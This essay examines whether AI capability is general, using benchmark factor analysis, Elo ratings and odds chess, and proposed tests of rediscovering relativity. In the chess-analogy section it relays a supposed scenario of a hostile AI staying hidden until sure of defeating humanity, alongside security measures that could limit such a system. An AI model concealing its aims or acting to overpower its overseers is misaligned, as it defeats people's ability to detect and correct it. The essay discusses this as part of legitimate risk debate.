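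Alexander's claim that the single factor explains about 80% of the variance in an AI's scores on "any benchmark" is too broad. Ruan and colleagues warn that such an analysis depends heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks. They used eight tests that a model can take by reading and writing text, so their result doesn't cover looking at pictures or managing a project for a month. They cite broadly similar results from other researchers. Ilić found that one factor explained 85% of performance on two collections of language tests, while Burnell and colleagues needed three factors to explain 82% on another. There is therefore good evidence for both a large common factor in language models' text-based scores and smaller, more specific factors.

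For animals, Alexander cited work showing that rats also have a *g*-like factor, a study of primates by Reader, Hager and Laland, and one by MacLean and colleagues that extended something similar to birds. He suggested that animal intelligence may be a fairly simple function of the number of neurons, much as an AI model's depends on its training data and its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), and that one law might cover both. He called this single law speculative and said that his argument did not depend on it. But a factor describes differences within the group tested, whether rats, species of primate or language models. Finding one in each group does not provide a common scale for comparing, say, rats with language models.

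### A common factor need not be a mechanism

Between the ages of four and fourteen, children's height, vocabulary and running speed all increase, through different processes. A principal component analysis of children across that age range would find a large first component, even though no general ability underlies all three. To check that age explains the correlations, a researcher can compare children of the same age, among whom the correlations should be much weaker.

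Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, could have the same effect as age. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, each tenfold increase in compute raised the first component by about the same amount. Larger models are usually also trained on more text, which contains more law, more cookery and more computer code. A model could therefore improve at all these subjects at once by learning each of them separately. Comparing models trained with the same amount of compute would help to test this explanation, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because some developers prepare their training data more carefully than others, and better data could also raise every score.

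In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can produce a general factor even when no general ability exists. Suppose there are a thousand small skills, and having one makes a person no more likely to have another. If each test draws on a random 750 of them, any two tests will share about 562, or three-quarters of the skills each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.75. The first component of five such tests will explain 80% of the variance, as in the example above.

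This gives sceptics only limited help. General-purpose capability means only that one system does well at many kinds of task, and a system with 950 of Thomson's thousand skills would do well at every test. Even if Pinker is right that such a system is a large bundle of gadgets, it could still do most people's jobs. The mechanism does affect how far anyone can extrapolate. A model with a general method for solving problems should also do fairly well at tasks its developers never thought of, while a model with many separate skills will do well only where its training supplied the right ones.

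Ruan and colleagues could accurately predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps) using only simple benchmarks and the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. This would not be possible if the skills involved were unrelated. But they also found that programming ability drove the agents' performance, so the prediction supports a link between particular skills at least as much as it supports a single general ability.

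*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well language models forecast events in simulated worlds with many agents. Models that did well on it also tended to do well on three other forecasting benchmarks, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. Each comparison included only four to six models. Even with six models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.79 runs from slightly below zero to 0.98. Pooling the comparisons gave a correlation of 0.73, which chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. The link is probably real, but all four benchmarks involve forecasting, so it doesn't show that models good at forecasting are good at much else.

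### One number for every model

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Alexander described as "a sort of IQ-type number for AI". *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) traces the index to a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues and describes its figures as estimates from item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing candidates who sat different papers. In a common version, a candidate's expected score on a test is

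1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong candidates from weak ones. If a is 1, a candidate whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and one whose ability is two units higher should score 88%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. The method is useful for AI because benchmarks go out of date quickly. An old model and a new one may have no test in common, but it can still compare them if enough models in between took both the old tests and the new ones.

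The method assumes a single ability and doesn't prove that one exists, since it would produce a number for each model even if the underlying skills were unrelated. The evidence for generality comes from how well the formula fits, and especially from whether an ability estimated from some benchmarks predicts scores on others. Alexander's remark that the index matches people's impressions of the models is weaker support, because benchmark results may have helped shape those impressions.

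Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. The essay quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and two well-known forecasts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and thought that human-level AI by 2027 required only "extrapolation of straight lines". Both forecasts need a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of intelligence. But a child's progress from preschool to high school may be a series of different changes that happen in that order.

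Item response theory does not remove this difficulty. Someone could stretch the top half of the ability scale to twice its length, redraw the curves to match, and fit every score exactly as well as before. The scores therefore determine which model is ahead but not, by themselves, how far ahead it is. Alexander's central argument still holds, because "GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3" depends only on order. But a date found by extending a straight line through the index to human level would have been different if Epoch had chosen a different scale.

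It is also hard to extend the scale beyond people. *Artificiality's First Exam* tries to do so with test items that a language model certifies, so that no human needs to be able to answer them. Of the 107 valid items, Qwen3-14B certified 51, Phi-4-reasoning certified 38, and the smaller Qwen3-8B certified 32. Few items were suited to machines stronger than the certifying model, and none went beyond a certain level. How much of the scale above people can be measured therefore depends on which model certifies the items, somewhat as Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of reference machine.

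### No free lunch and super-sized machines

Pinker's claim that any system is good at some problems and not others resembles the No Free Lunch theorems in mathematics, which state that all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible tasks. For example, suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. Of the eight possible strings, the rule "repeat the second digit" is right for 000, 100, 011 and 111, and the rule "switch to the other digit" is right for the remaining four. Every other rule also gets four out of eight, because each of the four possible beginnings can continue in two ways and the guess matches only one of them.

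So no method can be best overall if all eight strings occur equally often. In the real world, which has many patterns, they do not. The theorems also apply to human brains, so if they ruled out a machine with general ability, they would also rule out a person who can learn both to cook and to do accounts. They do show that every learner relies on assumptions about the world and would fail in a world where those assumptions were false. Pinker's claim is true in that sense, but this does not prevent a machine from outdoing people at the tasks people care about. The theorems do not show whether those tasks have enough in common for one learner to master them all.

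Alexander also answered the philosophical objection by retelling a parody. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, published by Garfinkel and colleagues in 2017, argues that machines could never be larger than people. In Alexander's retelling, size is not a single quantity, because a snake can be many feet long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing in it. The parody concludes that nobody should call a machine "bigger" than a human. But a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a human, and Alexander concluded that words like "bigger" and "smarter" are ambiguous in close cases but perfectly useful in extreme ones.

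The parody refutes the argument that things with many dimensions can't be compared at all. A cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is bigger however anyone weights those measurements. But the weighting is irrelevant only because the ship exceeds the person on every measurement. A ten-metre snake as thin as a pencil is longer than a person but narrower and lighter, and making it longer would not make it wider. The parody doesn't settle whether AI systems are coming to exceed people in every ability, as the ship does in every measurement, or only in some, like the snake.

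### Jaggedness

AI systems are at present very uneven by human standards, and this is compatible with a strong general factor. Suppose three generations of a model and a typical person take two tests, with these invented scores:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 80 | 10 |
| Middle model | 85 | 15 |
| Newest model | 90 | 20 |
| Typical person | 60 | 90 |

The tests correlate perfectly across the three models, so the first component explains 100% of the variance. But all three models do far better than the person on test A and far worse on test B. Principal component analysis can't detect this because it first subtracts each test's average and doesn't use the human scores. Ruan and colleagues' figure of nearly 80% and jaggedness are therefore not evidence against each other.

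Alexander agreed that AI is currently better than people at some things and worse at others, but thought that if it keeps improving, it should eventually overtake them even at the things it does relatively badly. The system in the invented example would do so, but it would need 14 more generations just to match people on test B. How long this takes for real systems depends on how fast their weakest skills improve. *GenOlympiad*, a 2026 test of image generators, compared successive releases from several developers and found that the later ones generally did better. Their handling of text and spatial reasoning had improved a lot, while their knowledge of the world had improved much more slowly.

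*CivWorldBench* found a more surprising weakness. One of its tasks asks language models to forecast the effect of a change to the simulated world. Always forecasting no effect would score zero, and nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3. They altered their forecasts as much after a dummy change as after a real one. These models could write fluently about cause and effect, so the result is a good example of a gap that general ability had not closed. However, giving one of the models study notes raised its score by 0.24, so part of the gap may have been due to missing knowledge.

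Both sides can use results like these. The image generators generally improved from one release to the next, as Alexander would expect. But some of their skills improved much faster than others, which fits Pinker's picture of separate mechanisms fairly well.

Some apparent gaps in a model's skills may only be occasional random errors. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, and a stricter test counts a question only if the model gets it right five times out of five. If the model has an independent 3% chance of error on each try, its score would fall to about 86% even though it lacks no skill. If it instead lacks the skill for a fixed 3% of questions and reliably answers the rest, its score would stay near 97%.

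People also make slips, so the fairest comparison would be with people given the same stricter test. But an employer who wants a machine to read ten thousand forms would care about its slips whatever their cause.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

Neither man's claim is easy to prove false as stated. A machine that beat people at ten thousand tasks and failed at one would still be "good at solving some problems but not others", and Alexander's "eventually" has no deadline. In his first letter, Pinker wrote that bets should be about "verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". The disagreement about generality does allow some such predictions.

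Alexander thinks that AI systems get better at many skills together, "often without specific attempts to train these additional skills". A developer could test this by training a model further on mathematics alone, then measuring it again on mathematics and on other tasks, such as contract law, map reading and meal planning. If repeated experiments produced large gains in mathematics and none elsewhere, they would count against a general method, while broad gains would count against the view that AI is a set of gadgets. Outsiders can't easily run this test on the best models, because they seldom know everything that the developers trained them on.

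Predicting the results of new exams would be easier to arrange. Forecasters would estimate each model's general ability from existing benchmarks and publish their predictions. After the models had finished training, examiners who had not seen the predictions would write questions in twenty unfamiliar fields and keep them secret until the exam, so that no model could have trained on them. If the single number predicted scores in nearly all the fields, a sceptic would have to explain why separate mechanisms improve together even in fields nobody had prepared them for. If it predicted well only in fields close to the old benchmarks, general-purpose capability would look much narrower than the index implies. Ruan and colleagues took a step in this direction by committing in advance to formulas they would check against later models.

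Alexander's answer on jaggedness needs a named weakness and a date. One obvious candidate is models' trouble forecasting the effect of a change in *CivWorldBench*. He could predict that by the end of 2029 one general-purpose model will consistently beat a forecaster who always answers "none", including in new simulated worlds that sceptics design. If the Epoch index had climbed steeply by then but models still reacted as strongly to dummy changes as to real ones, this would count against his expectation that weak skills catch up, though it wouldn't refute the claim that they eventually will. If a model passed, Pinker could find another weakness, but a sceptic who had to do this every year, with smaller and stranger examples, would be pursuing what Lakatos called a degenerating programme.

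Much of the evidence people cite in this argument has a likelihood ratio close to one. A new record on a familiar benchmark should not surprise Pinker, who expects better gadgets, nor should another silly chatbot mistake surprise Alexander, who expects a period of unevenness.

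## Chess engines and predicting a winner without predicting the moves

Someone who accepts that one machine might outdo people at most tasks can still ask how it would cure ageing or defeat an army. Many advocates of such claims decline to say. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles compared people fighting such a machine to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster, and thought the details pointless because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". Advocates have a fair reason to avoid details, because each added detail makes a prediction less probable. But a claim that names no method is hard to criticise, and the chess analogy is their main argument that it can still be tested.

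### Kasparov and his random double

The idea that nobody can predict a greater intelligence is older than the chess analogy. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that people can sometimes predict what an intelligence greater than their own will achieve, even when they can't predict its actions. He imagined playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If Yudkowsky could predict every move Kasparov would make, he could make those moves himself and play at least as well. Yudkowsky played only about two games a year,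 so he couldn't predict the moves, but he could predict that Kasparov would win.

Yudkowsky then imagined playing against a computer instead. For each position, he writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move, and the computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. His forecast for the next move is the same for both opponents, but he would lose to Kasparov and easily beat the computer, which sometimes makes terrible moves by chance. If Kasparov makes a move that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, he has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed, while an unlikely move by the computer is probably a blunder. So a forecast of the result can contain information that forecasts of single moves leave out.

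The next day, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky called the claim that Kasparov would win a "testable, falsifiable prediction", because a draw or a loss would refute it. He also gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport.

Readers objected that there is nothing special about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A pinball's path is very hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room at about that temperature, though nobody can say when the heating will come on. The readers were right that such predictions are ordinary, and this helps Yudkowsky's argument. But each prediction needs its own support. We expect the pinball to reach the bottom because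 of gravity, the thermostat to hold the temperature because of its design, and Kasparov to win because, as one reader pointed out, he has a record of beating other masters.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the argument to superintelligence in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They write that they can't predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a leading chess program, but that it would certainly beat them. They expect that as AIs acting in the real world get smarter, their actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that they will get what they are aiming for.

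### What an Elo rating predicts

For chess, the Elo rating system turns this kind of confidence into numbers. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 400-point rating lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91. With an 800-point lead, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so doubling the lead from 400 to 800 points raises them from 10:1 to 100:1.

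An engine rated 800 points above its opponent should score about 99 points in a hundred games. If there were no draws, it would have about a 0.3% chance of losing five or more. Five losses would be strong evidence that the rating was wrong, and this test doesn't require predicting any moves.

After each chess game, the rating system compares a player's score with the expected score and adjusts the player's rating by a fixed multiple of the difference. If the multiple is ten, a player with a 400-point lead gains about 0.9 points for a win and loses about 9.1 for a defeat, so keeping the lead takes about ten wins for every loss. The rating therefore summarizes many games with the same rules and starting position, and it predicts the results of more games of that kind.

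The predictions are less exact when the gap is very large. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and gave Stockfish 14 a rating of 3549. The formula gives titotal an expected score of about one point in 1.3 million games, which nobody could check directly. Engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so those ratings may not match the human scale exactly. Still, few people would bet on the human. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* says its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, winning a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters together won one. Nobody has held that contest, but the bet relies on AlphaZero's record in the same game.

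### Noughts and crosses, and a missing queen

In some games even unlimited intelligence would be of little use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* acknowledges that in noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw, even against a perfect player. A machine's expected score against that person would be 0.5 and its rating lead zero, however intelligent it was. Luck also limits how much skill helps. A very good poker player will beat a poor one over a thousand hands but can easily lose any one of them, and a conflict between people and a machine might happen only once.

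Chess players have long used handicaps, called odds, to make uneven games interesting. The stronger player starts without one or more pieces, and the results show how much material offsets a difference in skill. titotal played Stockfish 14 at several odds. When the engine started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, the engine won about half. Without a rook, it won nearly every time, and titotal needed about fifty games to win once.

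A 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 rating points, and titotal was rated about 2,450 points below Stockfish, so the queen was worth roughly 2,800 points. titotal concluded that some disadvantages are too great for any intelligence to overcome, and that Miles's argument would have wrongly implied that Stockfish was the favourite even without its queen.

However, Stockfish is not designed to play at odds, with pieces missing from its side. It searches for the best move against perfect replies. Without a queen, every move loses against perfect replies, so its search does little to favor moves that would confuse a person. Volunteers have adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play at odds against strong but imperfect opponents. In the LessWrong discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a good amateur reported beating Stockfish 16 on the first try when it started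 without a rook, but "getting crushed" by Leela when it started without a queen.

Several versions of Leela have played strong opponents. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers slow games for prize money against players ranging from club level to international master, and blitz (very fast) games against some of the world's top fifty grandmasters. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to win a series of blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight.

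| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time per player | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 83% of 18 games |
| Top-fifty grandmasters | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 75% of 59 games |
| Jerusalem field | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% of 31 games |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 41% of 34 points |

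The Elo formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. Leela played without a rook in Jerusalem and scored 71% against players with an average rating of 2166. That score implies a lead of about 155 points, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321, which is master strength. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, Leela would break even against a player rated about 2400 when playing without a rook, and against one rated about 2600 when playing without a knight.

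These results support the advocates in one respect. A master with an extra rook is no longer certain to beat every computer in a slow game, though for decades this seemed obvious. The engine wins by complicating the position until the human makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat it with an extra rook played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

Other results support titotal. Leela's performance without a rook was nearly 600 rating points lower in slow games than in blitz, so people did much better when they had time to think. Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, lost more than he won against Leela on his first day but finished ahead by 20 points to 14. Practice had helped him, and his early losses did not end the contest.

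A material advantage is also worth more to stronger players. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to an international master but perhaps fifty to an average eight-year-old.

Neither side could have worked out the break-even points from the engines' ordinary ratings, because a rating is a poor guide to games unlike those in which the engine earned it. Stockfish is usually slightly stronger than Leela in normal chess, but that is little help in predicting how it will play without a queen. It can also go wrong in unusual positions under the normal rules. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* argues that Stockfish is no "chess superintelligence", partly because it misjudges fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely.

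### Goals, rules and pieces in the real world

In chess, the rules define winning. Yudkowsky's prediction that he would reach the airport likewise depended on knowing that his friend wanted him to catch his flight. He and Soares claim that a superintelligence will reach "whatever destination" it is steering toward, but they don't think anyone can now choose that destination reliably. If people infer a machine's goal only from what it did, no result could count against the claim, so someone has to name the goal beforehand to make the claim falsifiable.

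Arbital suggests inferring a system's goal from its past results and predicting more of the same. It also argues that some steps, such as collecting energy, are useful for many different goals, so they may be easier to predict than the goal itself. Both suggestions could produce real tests. Yudkowsky and Soares treat whether an AI truly wants anything as a matter of definition, but an essay in The Hinternet objects that the answer affects what the AI will do. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about Stockfish, since its rating predicts its results equally well whether or not it wants anything. For a more general system, researchers would at least have to show that it pursues the same goal when its circumstances change.

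Unlike chess, the real world has no fixed list of legal moves. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that someone playing a real game of chess could bribe the opponent, drug them or switch the pieces while they weren't looking. *Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, calls a domain rich if people can't search all its best strategies and can't easily prove that a given outcome is out of reach. It puts logical noughts and crosses at one end of its scale and the real world at the other. Advocates conclude that the limit on skill in noughts and crosses disappears in the real world, where a cleverer player can find moves that nobody has thought of.

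This is a good reason not to rely on noughts and crosses for reassurance. But it also weakens the analogy with Stockfish, whose rating comes entirely from legal moves on a board. If players could bribe and drug each other, the rating could no longer be used to predict who was likely to win. More options may favour the more intelligent side, but they also make the contest less like the ones that justified confidence in the prediction.

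In this analogy, the pieces are people, money, weapons, computers and electricity. titotal argues that if people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face the world's armies while still depending on people for power and servers. A reader replied that a clever AI would stay hidden until it was sure of winning. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, distinguishes intelligence from power and suggests ways to take away some of the AI's pieces, such as better security at AI companies and biology laboratories. Nobody knows whether the resulting handicap would be more like losing a knight or losing a queen, and titotal accepts that the chess experiment provides very little evidence about this.

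### The missing rating

The most serious difficulty is that no superintelligence has ever competed with people, so there are no past results from which to calculate a real-world equivalent of an Elo rating. Without such results, the argument can easily become circular. If "more intelligent" means "better at achieving goals", it is true by definition that the more intelligent side will tend to achieve its goals. Elo avoids this by using the results of past games to predict future ones.

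Advocates can answer that people have sometimes had good reason to expect a winner before it had a track record. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a parable, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, about gods who each sponsor a kind of living thing. Two million years ago, the god of early humans announces that it has nearly won. The other gods ask how, since its creatures have no claws, armour or poison, and the redwood-god can't see which part of an ape's body will produce rocket fuel. The god of early humans can't tell them, but its creatures later reach the moon.

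The parable shows that a method can exist even when we can't describe it. It is weaker evidence about who will win, because its authors chose a case whose result they already knew. The bacteria-god points out that brains had not been much of an advantage for billions of years, and the whale-god points out that whales have bigger brains. A cautious observer would have had little reason to expect the apes to win, and so would have been wrong. Without a rating, a confident forecast of human victory is therefore as hard to justify as a confident forecast of human defeat.

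Researchers could start building something like a rating before a superintelligence exists. They could have AI systems and teams of people run simulated companies, negotiate contracts or defend computer networks, and give the AI less money, time or information in some rounds, as in odds chess. They would publish the expected scores beforehand and keep adding contests that neither side had practised. If an AI's results in earlier contests predicted its results in new ones, and it kept winning with larger handicaps, advocates would have much better grounds for extending the chess analogy. If each new kind of contest changed the ranking, as removing a queen can do for chess engines, there would be very little support for a forecast about a contest with all of humanity.

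## Rediscovering relativity as a test of superintelligence

Nobody can yet stage a contest between a superintelligence and humanity, so several researchers have proposed testing models on hard scientific problems that people have already solved. A developer would train a model only on what people knew before a great discovery, then see whether it makes the discovery. The usual example is Einstein's relativity. In special relativity (1905), measurements of time and distance depend on how the observer is moving. In general relativity (1915), gravity is a curving of space and time. Either theory would give advocates a named problem, which most claims about superintelligence lack.

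### The Einstein Test

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, published a detailed version in January 2025. They call the discoveries they have in mind "creative and disruptive insights". The new concepts must be absent, in any appreciable form, from everything people knew beforehand, and must change human affairs afterwards. Lucky finds such as penicillin don't count, and nor do the results of exhaustive search. Benrimoh and colleagues would start with physics and mathematics, where experts can check whether a machine's theory is formally equivalent to the historical one even if it looks different. The test has six steps:

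1. The developers describe their AI and how they will train it, and a committee checks the plan for bias towards a particular answer.
2. The committee reveals which discovery it has chosen. The developers may not tune the system for it.
3. The committee provides a dataset of everything known before the discovery and nothing from after it. This can include simulated sights and sounds, since scientists learn from more than text.
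4. The developers train the AI on this data, under supervision, and the AI can go back to the data during the test.
5. The committee gives the AI questions that were unsolved at the time. Historians of science help to word them so that they contain no hint of the answer, or even that there is one.
6. A separate team answers the AI's requests for experimental results, but only if the experiment was possible at the time. The AI may design new apparatus, and the team may refuse an experiment that would cost far more than the original discovery did.

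The run ends when the AI believes it has succeeded, asserts a wrong answer or gives up. It passes only if it produces ideas that are formally equivalent to relativity or that include it, so an incomplete theory fails.

Benrimoh and colleagues say that a pass would "strongly indicate the possibility" of machine superintelligence, because the machine would have matched the greatest human insights. They would call one discovery remarkable and five or ten extraordinary. Systems that passed would then train on everything known today and work on pressing global problems, including medical and political ones. A failure would prove much less, since a machine limited to old data might still do well with today's. They expect only that some of the systems on the way to superintelligence will pass. One failure would therefore hardly count against their view, though decades of failures by every system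 would.

It is not obvious what should count as passing the test. In 1904 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz published very nearly the equations that Einstein derived a year later, but he kept the ether, the invisible medium that was supposed to carry light. A model that corrected Lorentz's equations might produce a theory formally equivalent to special relativity without Einstein's new idea about time. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that some tests could also measure how close a machine comes to the right value of a physical quantity. This would work well for general relativity, which predicts that the sun's gravity bends passing starlight by twice as much as a Newtonian estimate. Einstein published the smaller figure in 1911, before he had completed the theory, so a model's answer would help distinguish the full theory from a partial one.

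### What Hassabis, Altman and Deutsch would accept

Demis Hassabis has proposed much the same test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, a lower bar than superintelligence. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes a January 2025 interview in which he asked whether a system could have come up with relativity using the information Einstein had. A profile in TIME later that year gave general relativity as the example. In a conversation published in early 2026, Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, he suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1910 and seeing whether it found general relativity. "For now, the answer is clearly no," he said. He would consider a system a candidate for AGI only after it had produced several inventions, such as new physics or a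 conjecture that mathematicians find meaningful, and he would then want an exhaustive search for weaknesses.

A 1910 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because special relativity was five years old by then, and in 1907 Einstein had already published the assumption that gravity and acceleration have the same effects. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models can't supply such assumptions. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity once it had Einstein's assumptions, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. If he is right, a dataset that ran to 1910 and included the German physics journals would contain much of what a model couldn't supply itself. His claim is falsifiable, because a model that reached those assumptions from earlier text would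 refute it.

Sam Altman suggested using an unsolved problem when he spoke with David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman imagined that a future GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, and could explain how it did so and why it chose the problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. The explanation matters to him because he thinks human thought is mainly about choosing motivations, as The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports. However, a language model can write a plausible but false account of its motives, so examiners would need records of what it did.

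Quantum gravity is unsolved, so a model can't have memorised the solution, but examiners also have no known solution to check its answer against. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physicists already have several elaborate candidate theories and lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. An AI could propose a better candidate, but only new observations could show that it was right.

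A first attempt appeared on 25 November 2026, when Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI, posted a quantum theory of gravity that he had developed over several months with GPT-6 Astra. The theory covers only empty space, depends on one step that the paper itself calls heuristic, and predicts nothing anyone can now measure, according to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat* reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, who favours a rival theory, thought it did not come close to a theory of quantum gravity. Nirmalya Kajuri was more positive and said that the calculations would once have taken years. Even a correct theory made this way would not meet Deutsch's condition, because the scientist chooses the question and judges the answers, as Chandrasekaran told the OpenAI Forum,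 according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

### Models trained only on old text

The easiest way to run a rediscovery test would be to tell a modern model to ignore everything after 1904. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, and instead considers models that never had it. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, though a model might still recognise the discovery behind a puzzle, as a physicist would.

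Other researchers have trained models from scratch on old text. *gpt1905 d34* describes one by Michael Hla, and *History LLMs* describes a family of them. The largest of all these models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on books, newspapers, patents and court cases (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Tokens | Still to discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
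| gpt1905 | Before 1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion | Both theories |
| History LLMs | Up to 1913 | 4 billion | 80 billion | General relativity |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion | Neither |

Hla also trained a model called GPT-1900 on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He gave it extra physics texts and then rewarded it for reasoning about observations that contradicted the physics of its time. One version scored 0.58 on his physics test, according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, and a later version did better. But the task was to explain why the old physics failed, which is easier than finding what should replace it.

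No model trained only on earlier text has come close to discovering relativity. Berecki, in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* ("No artificial Einstein"), reports that the Machina Mirabilis project tried to find both relativity and quantum physics this way and failed. The model Talkie's training data already include relativity, so it is better suited to tests involving later inventions, such as Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. Levine and colleagues tested whether Talkie could learn to program from a few examples. Its only correct programs were a single line long or made small changes to an example. In one, it changed a plus sign to a minus to decode a cipher.

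These failures are poor evidence about what AI in general can do. The models are small, and old print is hard to scan. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple cleaning of the transcriptions raised this to 70%. They estimated in April 2026 that they could collect enough old text to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT, which is far behind current models. An advocate and a sceptic would both have expected models like these to fail, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. The strongest models might have a chance, but their training data includes Einstein's work.

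### Leaks and hints

Contamination is especially damaging to this test because a single paragraph can contain the whole answer. An 1890s physics book might have a modern introduction that mentions Einstein, or a library might misdate a later book. Modern transcription software can insert modern facts into old pages. Levine and colleagues filtered their data for anachronisms, but an early version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the larger version learned details of the Second World War. They also used a modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers during its later training, and they admit that this influenced talkie's behaviour.

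Researchers can test whether later text has leaked into a model's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how surprising a description of each event is to a model and asking the model questions about it. If a model trained on text up to 1913 can answer questions about 1950, later text has leaked in. But a modern AI model selected the events, so the check favours events covered in that model's training data. It could easily miss a small leak, such as a footnote about clocks on moving trains.

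Even a modest risk that the answer leaked can make a pass much weaker evidence of inventiveness. Suppose an inventive model has a 30% chance of passing a test with no leak, and an uninventive one has a 1% chance. A pass would then favour inventiveness by 30 to 1. If there is a 20% chance that the answer leaked, and any model with the answer passes, the inventive model's chance of passing rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%, and the uninventive one's to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8%. The ratio falls from 30 to about 2.

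Examiners can also give the answer away, because they already know the theory. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against this, but one of their own sample questions asks the machine to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, and it is a consequence of relativity, so the question contains much of the solution. Hla's training has a similar problem, because it includes the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay, which all turned out to be important. A physicist in 1900 faced many other unexplained results and didn't know which ones would matter.

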